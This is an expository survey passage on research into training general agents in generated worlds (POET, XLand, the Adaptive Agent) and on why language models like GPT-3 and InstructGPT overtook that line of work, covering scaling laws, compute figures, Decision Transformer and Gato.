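
The third operation mattered most. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET moved a copy to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping until, after several hundred rounds, it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the original walker, which was still crouching after the same amount of training. Across three full runs, about half of all attempts to replace a walker with one from another course succeeded. Without these transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category.

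The team also trained new walkers directly on five courses that POET had generated and solved. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to pass, because the walkers learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. Gradually making a course harder until it matched the target, with as much computation as POET had used, often worked for the easier courses but failed for the harder ones.

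These comparisons favour POET somewhat, since the team picked the test courses from those POET had already solved. They show that wandering through many problems can lead to skills that direct training misses, but Wang and colleagues say that POET can't guarantee reaching any particular skill. Its worlds were also very limited. Clune admits that no setting of those numbers would ever produce a door, a game of chess or a piece of mathematics. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the follow-up paper, says the original still struggled to balance creativity and optimisation. DeepMind's XLand was a much larger attempt along similar lines.

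A richer generator would need a way to measure which worlds are worth generating. Simply rewarding worlds that make agents more intelligent would not work. Clune borrowed an example from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, in which you start with bacteria and breed those that do best on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so you would have no way to choose among them. Clune had some ideas for a better measure but no answer, and he thought finding one could be the key to general AI.

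### "Reward is enough"

A year after GPT-3, four DeepMind researchers made the boldest version of the argument in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They hypothesised that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that an agent has these abilities because they help it earn more reward from its environment. One reward in one environment would be enough, without a generator of worlds, provided the environment was as complex as the natural world. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it would have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and perhaps found a company.

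They also conjecture that powerful agents that learn by trial and error will in practice develop such abilities if placed in a complex enough environment. This could be false even if the first claim is true. The best possible pebble collector might need language, even if no learning program that starts from random behaviour ever learns it.

Silver and colleagues also don't expect human data to be enough, because an agent that learns from a fixed record depends on what others have already done. A large record of squirrels gathering nuts, for example, is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can find out what it is missing and test new ideas.

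In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley (2022) object to using a single number as the reward and want separate rewards for separate objectives. The 2021 paper had already said that one number can represent a weighted combination of goals. This dispute is about the form of the reward, and its outcome matters little to the idea that rich worlds produce general ability.

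Herbert Roitblat's criticism, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), is more damaging. He calls the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says that Silver and colleagues support it by repeating it instead of giving specific evidence. Their paper already contains part of a reply. They accept that one can produce any behaviour by choosing a reward to fit it, which would make the hypothesis trivial, but they make a stronger claim, that many ordinary rewards would lead to intelligence in a rich environment. That gives the hypothesis some content, but Roitblat still seems right about the evidence. Their examples of success are Go, chess, Atari games and robotic gripping, which they describe as far narrower than the world animals face. And if an agent failed to become intelligent, a defender could always say that the environment wasn't rich enough or the agent wasn't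 good enough.

The paper offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, which may matter more to anyone trying to build one than whether the hypothesis is true. An agent that moves at random on a beach will eventually pick up a pebble, but it won't found a company by accident, so it can't discover that founding one brings reward. The same difficulty had led AlphaStar's designers to rely on human replays. Silver and colleagues acknowledge the problem of learning from limited experience and say they prefer to address it directly, without the simplifying assumptions other researchers use to avoid it.

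## What did XLand and the Adaptive Agent achieve?

In July 2021, a year after GPT-3, DeepMind made its largest attempt to produce general ability by training agents in generated worlds. Its announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), starts from the narrowness of AlphaZero. The new agents were meant to use one fixed set of parameters to play games they had never seen in XLand's simulated 3D worlds. In January 2023, a second DeepMind team published the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which worked out the hidden rules of unfamiliar XLand tasks about as quickly as people did. The two projects largely solved the supply problem that had held back POET and hide-and-seek. It is much less clear how useful their agents' generality was outside XLand, because neither team tested that.

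### How an XLand task is put together

Each task combines a world, a game and co-players. The world is the terrain, the starting positions of the objects and players, and the gadget each player carries. One gadget freezes an object for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds. The game gives every player a goal. The co-players are the policies controlling the other one or two players.

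The same goal can be easy or hard depending on the rest of the task. An agent whose goal is to be near the purple sphere only has to stand still if it starts next to the sphere. If the sphere starts out of sight at the top of a slope, the agent may have to find it and stop it rolling away, perhaps while a rival keeps removing the agent from the world.

Stooke and colleagues used about 200 *predicates*, their name for the simple conditions that make up a goal. A goal offers one or more options, and the agent has to make every predicate in at least one option true. Their example has two options:

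(hold purple sphere AND near yellow sphere)

OR (near yellow sphere AND see opponent AND NOT opponent holds yellow sphere)

The agent earns 1 point for each time step in which the goal is true and 0 otherwise. If the agent is standing next to the yellow sphere with empty hands, looking at an opponent whose hands are also empty, the second option is true and it earns a point per step. If the opponent then picks up the yellow sphere, the agent stops scoring. It can start scoring again by grabbing the purple sphere and staying close to the yellow one, whoever is holding it. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, so no score can exceed 900.

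With three options of three predicates each, the system can express more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. The agent sees a first-person image, senses whether it is holding something, and receives an encoding of its own goal. It doesn't see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it is succeeding.

### Choosing what to practise

Most of these tasks are useless to any particular agent because they are far too easy or far too hard. Before training on a proposed task, the program therefore played it ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random. It kept the task only if the results passed three tests. (The numbers are examples from the paper, since the real thresholds varied.)

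- The agent must not have mastered the task already. One setting would reject it if the agent scored more than 450 in any of the ten games.
- The agent must reliably beat the random player, for instance by more than 2 points in all ten games. Otherwise the task is probably still too hard to learn from.
- The random player must do badly, with an average below 5, say. Otherwise the task takes no skill.

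The thresholds that suit an agent change as it improves, so the team adjusted them through *population-based training*. Several agents trained side by side, each with its own thresholds and learning rate, and the program periodically compared them on a separate set of validation tasks. When one agent was clearly better than another, the program replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly altered the copy's settings.

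The team trained five such populations in succession, called generations. Each new generation started with fresh networks and learned partly by *distillation*, which means training one network to match the action probabilities of another, here the best agent of the previous generation. That agent also joined the pool of co-players. Earlier research had found that a student trained by distillation often overtakes its teacher. As a check, the team kept training the fourth generation for as long as the fifth, and the fifth still performed better.

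The first two generations of agents trained with a different reward, meant to make them explore. An agent that can't see its score has a reason to leave things alone, since moving an object might end a rewarding state without its noticing. Under the different reward, called *self reward-play*, the goal flips each time the agent achieves it. If the goal is to put a cube near a pyramid, the agent earns a point for bringing them together, then another for separating them, and so on. This teaches it to change things, but not to keep a goal satisfied. Generations three to five used the ordinary reward.

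### What the percentages measure

The team tested the agents on 11,746 tasks whose games and worlds it had kept out of training.

| Measure on the test tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

*Participation* is the share of tasks in which the agent scored at all, even a single point out of 900. The 5% in which the final agent never scored were tasks that a person couldn't do either, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object. So the agent scored in every test task that was possible.

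The other two rows show how well the agent played. Raw scores aren't comparable across games, because the best possible score might be 800 in one game and 50 in another. The team divided the agent's score in each game by the best score that a reference group of agents could achieve, then ranked the games from worst to best. A 10th percentile of 82% means the agent reached at least 82% of the reference score in nine games out of ten. The team preferred percentiles to an average, which can hide complete failure on a small group of games.

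The final agent's median normalised score was 112%, although the paper's formula defines the score as a number between 0 and 1. During training, the team kept adding its newest agents to the reference group, so the standard rose with them. For the test results, it used a fixed group of agents from earlier in the project, some of which had trained only on simpler kinds of game, so the final agent could score above 100%. In half of the games, it beat that group's best score by 12% or more. The score shows that the method had improved on DeepMind's earlier agents, but it doesn't measure how close the agent came to perfect play or how it compared with people.

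The 42 tasks that the team wrote by hand give a more absolute measure. The agent averaged 585 points on them, or 65% of the 900-point maximum. The highest achievable score is below 900 because even a perfect player needs time to reach the objects.

### What the agents could and couldn't do

The hand-written tasks included Capture the Flag, in which each player has to bring the opponent's cube back to its own base. The fourth-generation agent could reach the cube but often got lost on the way back. The fifth-generation agent usually made it back, and it also played both sides of hide and seek. DeepMind had kept these games out of training, but the agents had trained on parts of them. For example, they had trained with the goal "see the other player", but with a different goal for the opponent. The agents were good at new combinations of familiar parts, which is a real achievement but a weaker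 one than "unseen games" may suggest.

In one test, the target was on a higher floor with no ramp leading to it, a situation that never occurred in the training worlds. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab there and walked up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have had a general habit of moving objects around when stuck, and may not have been trying to make a ramp. In another test, the agent had to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. It rearranged the cubes for nearly a minute, stopping to look at them, and left them alone once the arrangement was right. The agent never saw its reward, so it must have recognised success from the image.

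The agent failed completely at some hand-written tasks. It fell into a chasm instead of bridging it, probably because every pit in its training worlds had a way out. It couldn't build several ramps in a row. When a co-player was following it, it also never led that player onto a particular floor, which would have required some understanding of how the other player behaved.

The team trained the agent for another 100 million steps, about 30 minutes, on each of a selection of hand-written tasks. Its average score rose from 39% of the 900-point ceiling to 77%, while an agent trained from scratch for the same 30 minutes reached only 9% and scored nothing on most of the tasks. The general agent even learned to lead its follower. These results are the strongest evidence in the paper that broad training had produced something reusable, and they are much better than the slight advantage that hide-and-seek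 training gave on new tasks.

### How much did the training aids matter?

The team also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. With task selection and self reward-play, new agents reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing either made them much worse, and with neither, the agent learned no meaningful policy. Later in training, task selection again mattered most, and removing it lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. Removing population-based training lowered the score by about 20%, and also replacing the specialised network with a simpler one lowered it by roughly another 30%.

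These results bear on the hope that a rich enough world and a simple reward would be sufficient. XLand was the richest world anyone had built for this purpose, and plain RL on a random selection of its tasks made no progress. A longer run might have succeeded, but in practice researchers had to design a way for the agents to start learning. They also designed the network around the logical form of the goals, with a separate value estimate for each option. They trained it to predict which predicates were true, using correct answers from the simulator. So the agents used no human demonstrations but had a strong prior about XLand.

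They also needed a great deal of experience. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, or about 850 years of play at normal speed, on 3.4 million different tasks.

### How observers read XLand in 2021

The results impressed many readers on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and its risks. One pseudonymous explainer, quoted in *What I Read: How Generally Capable Agents Trained* (2021), knew of no precedent for this level of generality in an RL agent. Daniel Kokotajlo went further in his post *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, calling the work "the GPT-1 of agent/goal-directed AGI". GPT-1 was the small first model in the series that led to GPT-3, and Kokotajlo expected the equivalent of GPT-3 to be two papers and a few orders of magnitude of computation away.

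One reader replied that XLand's physics never changed and its goals used only the simplest kind of logic, so the agents had much less to generalise over than you would expect from the number of games. Kokotajlo answered that humans, too, evolved in a world with a single set of physical laws. The reader responded that people still have to learn most of how the world works. A Bronze Age blacksmith, for example, knew a great deal about metals, none of it from his genes. Learning of this kind seems to me to be what XLand left out, and DeepMind tried something close to it next.

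Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner were more reserved in *Proposal: Scaling laws for RL generalization*. They described the agents as "behaving somewhat competently" and proposed experiments on how generalisation in RL depends on problem complexity. Without such measurements, nobody could say whether a few more orders of magnitude would have the effect Kokotajlo expected.

### The Adaptive Agent

The XLand agents of 2021 had to apply what they already knew. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, by Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), describes tasks that no agent could solve reliably on the first attempt, because agents also had to discover how their world worked.

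They did this by adding *production rules* to XLand. A rule has a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it disappear and the new ones take their place. The program could hide all or part of a rule from the agent.

Suppose an agent's goal is to hold a purple cube, but there isn't one. One hidden rule turns a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come near each other. Another makes the yellow sphere and a black pyramid vanish when they do. If the agent tries the pyramid first, it loses its only sphere and can't reach the goal in that attempt. If it gets another attempt and remembers what happened, it can try the black cube instead. On the third attempt, it can bring the sphere and the black cube together right away.

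AdA got these further attempts, called trials, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. In training, it had one to six trials per task. The world reset after every trial, but the agent's memory carried over until it moved on to a new task. This is *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an agent trains on so many tasks that it learns how to learn a new one. Ordinary RL changes the network's parameters slowly, over billions of steps, and the trained network can then adapt to a new task within minutes by in-context learning, as GPT-3 does.

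The method therefore depends heavily on memory. AdA used a version of the Transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, which can look back at stored records of earlier moments and use the ones relevant now. An older type of network that compresses its past into one running summary failed to adapt in these tasks, but adding a way to look back at stored records closed most of the gap.

### Choosing tasks by regret

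AdA's best curriculum ranked tasks by *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. This ruled out both tasks the agent had nearly mastered and impossible ones. If the best score is 100 and the agent gets 95, the regret is only 5. In an impossible task both scores are 0, so the regret is 0. A task in which the agent gets 30 out of a possible 100 has a regret of 70 and is worth practising.

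The best possible score is normally unknown, so the team estimated regret from errors in the agent's predictions, assuming that an agent which predicts badly still has something to learn. The program kept an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates. It sometimes drew a task from the archive for training. Otherwise it tried out a new task, which replaced the archived task with the lowest estimate if the new task's estimate was higher. The estimates used only the last trial, so the archive favoured tasks that the agent still did poorly on after practice. This curriculum beat an updated version of the 2021 filter, especially when the agent had many trials, and both were far better than choosing tasks at random.

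When trained from scratch, a network with 265 million parameters in its Transformer did worse than one with 23 million. The team solved this by distillation, training the small network first and using it as a teacher for the large one's first 4 billion steps. The large network then clearly did better. The teacher had also learned from scratch, so this brought in no human data. Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size and their combined experience was no greater than that of an agent trained without a teacher. Bauer and colleagues suspect that a network learns poor representations early in training and keeps them, and that a new student avoids this.

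The largest AdA had 533 million parameters in total. As far as the team knew, it was the largest model anyone had trained from scratch with RL.

### Did AdA learn as fast as people?

The single-player version of AdA improved with extra trials on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. A separate version also trained on two-player tasks with a shared goal. It improved on almost 90% of its own test tasks, and pairs of copies learned to divide the work.

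The team then compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved from trial to trial, and AdA's median score rose at least as fast as theirs, particularly over the first few trials. In one task, where combining the wrong pair of objects made them vanish, AdA spent its first trials testing combinations and then took shorter and shorter routes. After eight trials, AdA scored nearly as well as a version trained further on the test tasks.

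The comparison with human players is better evidence of how fast each side improved than of how skilled it was. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also reported each side's scores relative to its own best. AdA succeeded at some tasks that people failed, probably because these needed precise control. People solved others that AdA couldn't, including one that requires using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely comes up in XLand.

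"Human timescale" also refers only to the minutes spent on the new task. AdA had already trained on the same kind of task for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years at normal speed. The people had lived for perhaps a few decades and had spent almost all of that time on other things.

### More parameters, memory and tasks

AdA also provided some of the measurements missing in 2021. As the team increased the size of the Transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters, the agent's scores rose in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. Larger networks helped most when the agent had several trials and on the tasks it found hardest. A longer memory had a similar effect. Increasing the pool of tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also raised scores, and the larger of two networks gained more.

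A similar pattern had encouraged developers of language models to build larger ones. But the range of sizes was narrow, and once the team accounted for the amount of computation used, the largest model was not always the best choice. Tasks that were too simple could also limit the gains from a larger network. Scaling the method much further would therefore have required richer worlds as well as more chips, and people would have had to design the generators for those worlds.

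The length of training episodes mattered too. Agents trained on episodes of up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials, while agents trained on up to 24, with a longer memory, kept adapting for more than half an hour. AdA could also learn from demonstrations, though it had never trained on them. In one experiment, a better-trained agent controlled the player for the first trial, and AdA then did better than it would have alone, though not as well as the demonstrator. Some early tests with human demonstrators worked as well, but demonstrations didn't help when the task required something too far outside AdA's training.

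### The limits of both agents, and later versions

Every result for both agents comes from XLand. The hand-written tests used the same coloured shapes, controls, underlying physics and formal code for goals as the training tasks. The blacksmith objection applies less to AdA, which had to discover hidden rules about how its world worked, but those rules covered only which objects turned into which. Neither team tried its agent in another simulator or on a physical robot.

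The agents also couldn't use language and knew nothing about the real world. They could act on an encoded goal such as "hold the purple sphere", but they couldn't have followed a request in English to fetch a cup, and they couldn't have learned what a cup is for, even from more XLand tasks of the same kind, because XLand contained no cups. In hindsight, this makes Kokotajlo's comparison with GPT-1 look too generous. GPT-1 was weak, but it was trained on text about the real world, so its successors could become more useful by training on more such text.

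Later work in this line mostly reduced the computing needed for such experiments. XLand-MiniGrid (2023) moved XLand's goals and production rules onto a flat grid and ran the simulation on the same chips as the agent, which allowed millions of steps per second. Craftax (2024) did the same for a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and explores dungeons. These programs let university groups study problems that had previously required DeepMind's resources.

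Kinetix (2024) came closest to repeating the XLand experiment. Its agents trained on tens of millions of randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles, in which the goal was always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. They then solved some hand-made puzzles they had never seen and, with a little further training, some that agents trained from scratch failed completely. This supports Stooke and colleagues' finding that broad practice transfers to new tasks in the same kind of world, but Kinetix's world was, if anything, smaller than XLand.

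## What did GPT-3 offer that agents trained from scratch lacked?

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in May 2020, was trained only to predict the next token of text, but it could translate French, answer quiz questions and add two-digit numbers. It could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its input. No agent trained from scratch had shown comparable breadth. OpenAI also had a way to forecast how much better a larger model would predict text, while nobody had an equivalent method for game-playing agents.

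### GPT-3's results, good and bad

GPT-3 is a Transformer with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes its design as almost the same as that of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest came from other web pages, books and Wikipedia. The team filtered the Common Crawl data from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes.

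To test GPT-3 on a task, the team usually put 10 to 100 solved examples in its input, followed by an unsolved one. This is called a *few-shot* test, and a test with an instruction but no examples is called *zero-shot*.

LAMBADA, a test in which a model guesses the last word of a passage, shows what the examples contribute. Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word is the last, so a language model also gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Without examples, GPT-3 got 76.2% right. When the team rewrote the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and included solved examples, GPT-3 could infer that each blank needed exactly one word, and its accuracy rose to 86.4%. The same change lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in the study, which had 125 million parameters, by almost 20 points.

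| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: guess the last word | 86.4% | 68.0%, previous best |
| TriviaQA: quiz questions from memory | 71.2% | 68.0%, a system that could search 21 million documents |
| SAT analogies | 65.2% | 57%, average college applicant |
| Two-digit addition | 100% | About half, for a 13-billion-parameter version |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | Under 10%, for the same smaller version |
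| Five-digit sums | 9–10% | |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 49.4% | 50% by guessing; 76.1%, best specially trained model |
| Reading a word spelled backwards | 0.4% | |

GPT-3 seems to have calculated its answers to three-digit arithmetic problems rather than recalled them from its training text. Brown and colleagues searched the training data and found only 17 of 2,000 addition problems and 2 of 2,000 subtraction problems. GPT-3 also made mistakes typical of calculation, such as forgetting to carry a 1. The evidence is weaker for the published tests, because a bug had left some test material in the training data and retraining would have cost too much. The team estimated that this material made little difference to most scores.

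It is unclear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its input or recognised tasks it had seen in training, and Brown and colleagues leave the question open. Recognition seems a good explanation for translation, since the web contains many translated sentences. It works less well for an artificial task in which GPT-3 had to recover a word from a string like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", where its accuracy rose from 8% with no examples to 67% with 100.

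### A forecast of what more computation would buy

Four months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured how prediction improves with size. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss L, which is the prediction error −ln p averaged over the tokens of a text. The loss followed *power laws*:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

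L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters in a model that has plenty of data and training time. C is the amount of computation when the laboratory splits it optimally between a bigger model and more training. N_c and C_c are constants fitted to the measurements. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and using ten times the computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89.

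Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, meaning it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5%. With ten times the computation, the loss falls to 1.78 and the probability rises to about 17%. With a hundred times, they reach 1.59 and about 20%. These improvements are small for the money spent, but they were valuable because they were so regular. At a fixed number of parameters, the network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. Kaplan and colleagues could also roughly predict the result of a long training run from its early part. A laboratory could therefore train some cheap models, draw a line through their losses, and estimate the loss of a model costing a hundred times as much before paying for it.

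Brown and colleagues used GPT-3 to test that trend over two more orders of magnitude of computation and found at most a slight departure from it.

The forecast covered the loss, though, not particular abilities. No one could have predicted from the smooth curve that accuracy on three-digit addition would rise from under 10% in the second-largest model to 80% in the largest. The scaling laws are also empirical, with no theory to guarantee them. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local descriptions whose slope can differ from one range to another.

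Even so, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, records that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected this trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

RL had no comparable forecast in 2020. More computation had made AlphaZero better at Go, but no curve related skill at Go to anything a customer might want. DeepMind's scaling measurements for the Adaptive Agent came only in 2023 and covered only XLand tasks. This difference probably explains much of why the money went to language models. A company deciding whether to spend ten times as much on a language model could estimate the improvement and had good reason to expect it across many tasks. To build a bigger XLand, it would first have had to design a richer world, without being able to estimate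 the benefit.

### In-context learning in GPT-3 and the Adaptive Agent

Of the agents trained from scratch, the Adaptive Agent most closely resembles GPT-3. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* presents it as a step towards an "RL foundation model", meaning an agent that, like GPT-3, trains once on a vast range of tasks and then adapts to new ones from a little experience.

| | GPT-3 | Adaptive Agent |
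|---|---|---|
| Training signal | The next token of a text | Reward in simulated tasks |
| Source of tasks | Whatever people had written | A generator with over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks |
| How a person sets a task | Instructions or examples in ordinary language | A code for objects and relations |
| What it adapts from | Examples in its input | The results of its own actions, or a demonstration |
| Choice of what to practise | None, apart from using better sources more often | A curriculum that tracks the agent's ability |
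| Parameters | 175 billion | 533 million |

The Adaptive Agent's one advantage over GPT-3 was that it gathered its own evidence by experiment, whereas GPT-3 was given the examples in a few-shot test. The agent's skill looks more useful for finding out how an unfamiliar world works.

But its 10⁴⁰ tasks were all built from the same kinds of shapes, rules and relations, so generating more of them wouldn't have produced translation or arithmetic. GPT-3's tasks came from human text, which already contained an enormous variety of problems. Predicting the next line of a quiz or a list of translations is easier if the model works out the task from the earlier lines, so ordinary next-token training gives practice at in-context learning without anyone designing the tasks.

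Text also lets users state goals. XLand's designers wrote a program to check each condition, such as "near" or "holding". If they had wanted an agent to be polite, they would have needed a program that detects politeness. A GPT-3 user could just write the word. Brown and colleagues give "please tell me if this sentence describes something happy or something sad" as an example of an instruction that people understand at once, and it would probably be hard to express in XLand's code. Users could also introduce new words. The team told GPT-3 that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a narrator who got a Gigamuru from an uncle and loved to play it at home.

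That answer depends on knowing that people play instruments and give them as presents, the kind of fact an XLand agent had no way to learn. GPT-3's score on TriviaQA rose smoothly with model size, which suggests that larger networks stored more facts. Kaplan and colleagues had given similar reasons for studying language: people can express most reasoning tasks in it, and the world's text supplies plenty of data.

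Other people had already written the text GPT-3 was trained on, but the laboratory had to take it as it was. About 93% of it was English, and GPT-3's abilities reflect that. On BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations, it scored 39.5 translating from Romanian into English but only 21.0 from English into Romanian. The best specially trained systems scored nearly the same in both directions. Training on a copy of much of the web also meant that researchers could not be certain they had kept test tasks out of the training data, as they can with a generator like XLand's.

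### What similar amounts of computation bought

GPT-3 was expensive, and it might have done better simply because OpenAI spent more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, publishes estimates of training computation, measured in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). It gives no figure for the Adaptive Agent, but it lists a July 2021 DeepMind system called GOAT, which appears to be the earlier XLand agent.

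| System | Training computation (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 6.5 × 10²⁰ (older estimates exceed 10²³) | Superhuman play at Go |
| AlphaStar (2019) | 1.1 × 10²³ | Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, with the help of human replays |
| XLand agent (2021) | 2.4 × 10²² | Competent play in unseen XLand games |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | Uneven ability over dozens of language tasks |

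The figure for AlphaGo Zero is uncertain. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a report for the same organisation, puts it above 10²³, at least 150 times higher. Epoch AI's guide to its methods, *Estimation*, describes counting a network's passes over its training examples, but doesn't explain how to treat the computation used to produce those examples by self-play. This omission could explain the gap. AlphaZero, for instance, used far more chips to play games than to train the network, so a count that left out the games would miss most of the computation.

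For AlphaStar, independent estimates of compute agree more closely. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, alexlyzhov (2021) multiplied AlphaStar's total chip time by the chips' speed, assuming they ran at a third of capacity, and got 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about twice Epoch AI's figure and roughly equal to the figure he used for AlphaGo Zero.

GPT-3 used perhaps one and a half to three times as much computation as AlphaStar. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three, so the two could have used about the same amount. Extra computation therefore can't be the main reason for GPT-3's breadth. DeepMind used its computation to train an agent that was extremely good at one game, while OpenAI trained a model that was passable at a great many things. AlphaGo Zero's result was better as a demonstration of the strongest possible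 performance at a single task, but GPT-3's was much more promising as a route to general AI.

Developers' later spending followed GPT-3. Rahman and colleagues found that the first two models above 10²³ FLOP both played Go. By April 2024 they had identified 81 models above that level, of which 69 were language models, and their list contained no game-playing system later than 2017. (AlphaStar would just qualify on Epoch AI's newer estimate.)

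### How InstructGPT made the predictor useful

GPT-3 continued text, which often isn't what the user wants. When the team gave it the opening sentence of a news article, it often wrote replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. To get articles, they had to include three earlier ones in the input. Readers then judged correctly whether a short article was real or generated only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But most customers don't want to assemble three examples before asking for something.

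OpenAI made InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by training GPT-3 further on data from people, without changing its architecture. In the first stage, *instruction tuning*, people wrote good responses to a set of requests, and the model learned to imitate them. The second stage, *RL from human feedback*, began with people comparing several of the model's answers to the same request. Many of these requests came from users who had tried earlier versions through OpenAI's online service.

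Their choices trained a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score r. In the usual method, the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and RL makes high-scoring answers more likely.

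This reward model scores the learner's output, as the rules of the game did for AlphaZero. Because it is trained on human preferences, it can estimate what people would think of an apology or a summary, which the rules of Go can't score. RL had therefore returned, but the reward now came from a model of human preferences, and the policy could already write fluent English before RL training began.

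The improvement was large for the amount of extra training. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably than GPT-3, and *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) reports that people generally preferred InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only a small fraction of the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training the largest InstructGPT took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, hardly more than training GPT-3. Later in 2022, OpenAI used much the same method to make ChatGPT, which brought language models to the general public.

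Epoch AI's table lists 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training computation for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025. That is about 1,600 times the figure for GPT-3. Epoch AI projects that around 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. According to its 2026 overview, *AI scaling*, training with more computation, power and data has consistently led to better performance.

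## How did research on agents move to pretrained models?

After GPT-3, researchers who worked on agents started borrowing from language modeling. At first they adopted only the Transformer and the practice of training it on recorded sequences. Within a few years they were teaching language models themselves to play games.

### Decision Transformer: acting as prediction

Instead of having an agent learn by trial and error, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a network on records of earlier play, much as a language model trains on text. They wrote each recorded game as a sequence:

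R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

Here s is the situation, a is the action, and R is the *return-to-go*, the total reward from that step to the end of the game, which can be calculated from the record of a finished game. The network learned to predict each action from everything before it. To make it play, the user sets the return they want. If the user asks for 90 points and the first action earns 10, the program lowers the target to 80 for the next step.

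Asking for a high return lets the model do better than the average of its records. In one small demonstration, the records were random walks on a network of points, with a penalty of 1 for every step before the goal. If walks from one point took 3, 7 and 12 steps, plain imitation would mix all three, but asking for a return of −3 favours the first step of the shortest walk. The model found optimal routes this way without any expert examples.

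On four Atari games, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 recorded steps, 1% of what a DQN agent had experienced in training. Their method roughly matched CQL, a leading method for learning from records, on three of the games. On the fourth, *Qbert*, it scored 15 against CQL's 104, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. On simulated walking and running tasks, it averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for plain imitation. Some of this advantage may have come from concentrating on good examples, since imitating only the best records often worked about as well when records were plentiful.

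None of this required human data, since RL agents had produced the Atari records. But the method left out exploration, so it was open to the objection that *Reward is enough*, published the same year, raised against learning from fixed records.

### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

DeepMind extended this approach to hundreds of tasks at once. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe Gato, a Transformer, in *A Generalist Agent*. They limited it to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a real robot arm. They converted text, images, button presses and the forces on robot joints into one stream of tokens, and trained the network to predict the text and the actions.

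About 85% of Gato's training sequences were records of behaviour, and the rest were captioned images and text written by people. Specialist RL agents had generated the simulated behaviour, including play in all 16 Procgen games, so Gato learned to play games mostly from other agents. The team found it best to keep only episodes that earned at least 80% of the specialist's top sustained score.

Gato used the same parameters to caption photographs, chat, stack blocks and play Atari. On more than 450 tasks, it got at least halfway from a random player's score to that of the specialist for that task. It reached the average human score in 23 Atari games, although the specialists that had supplied its data still scored higher.

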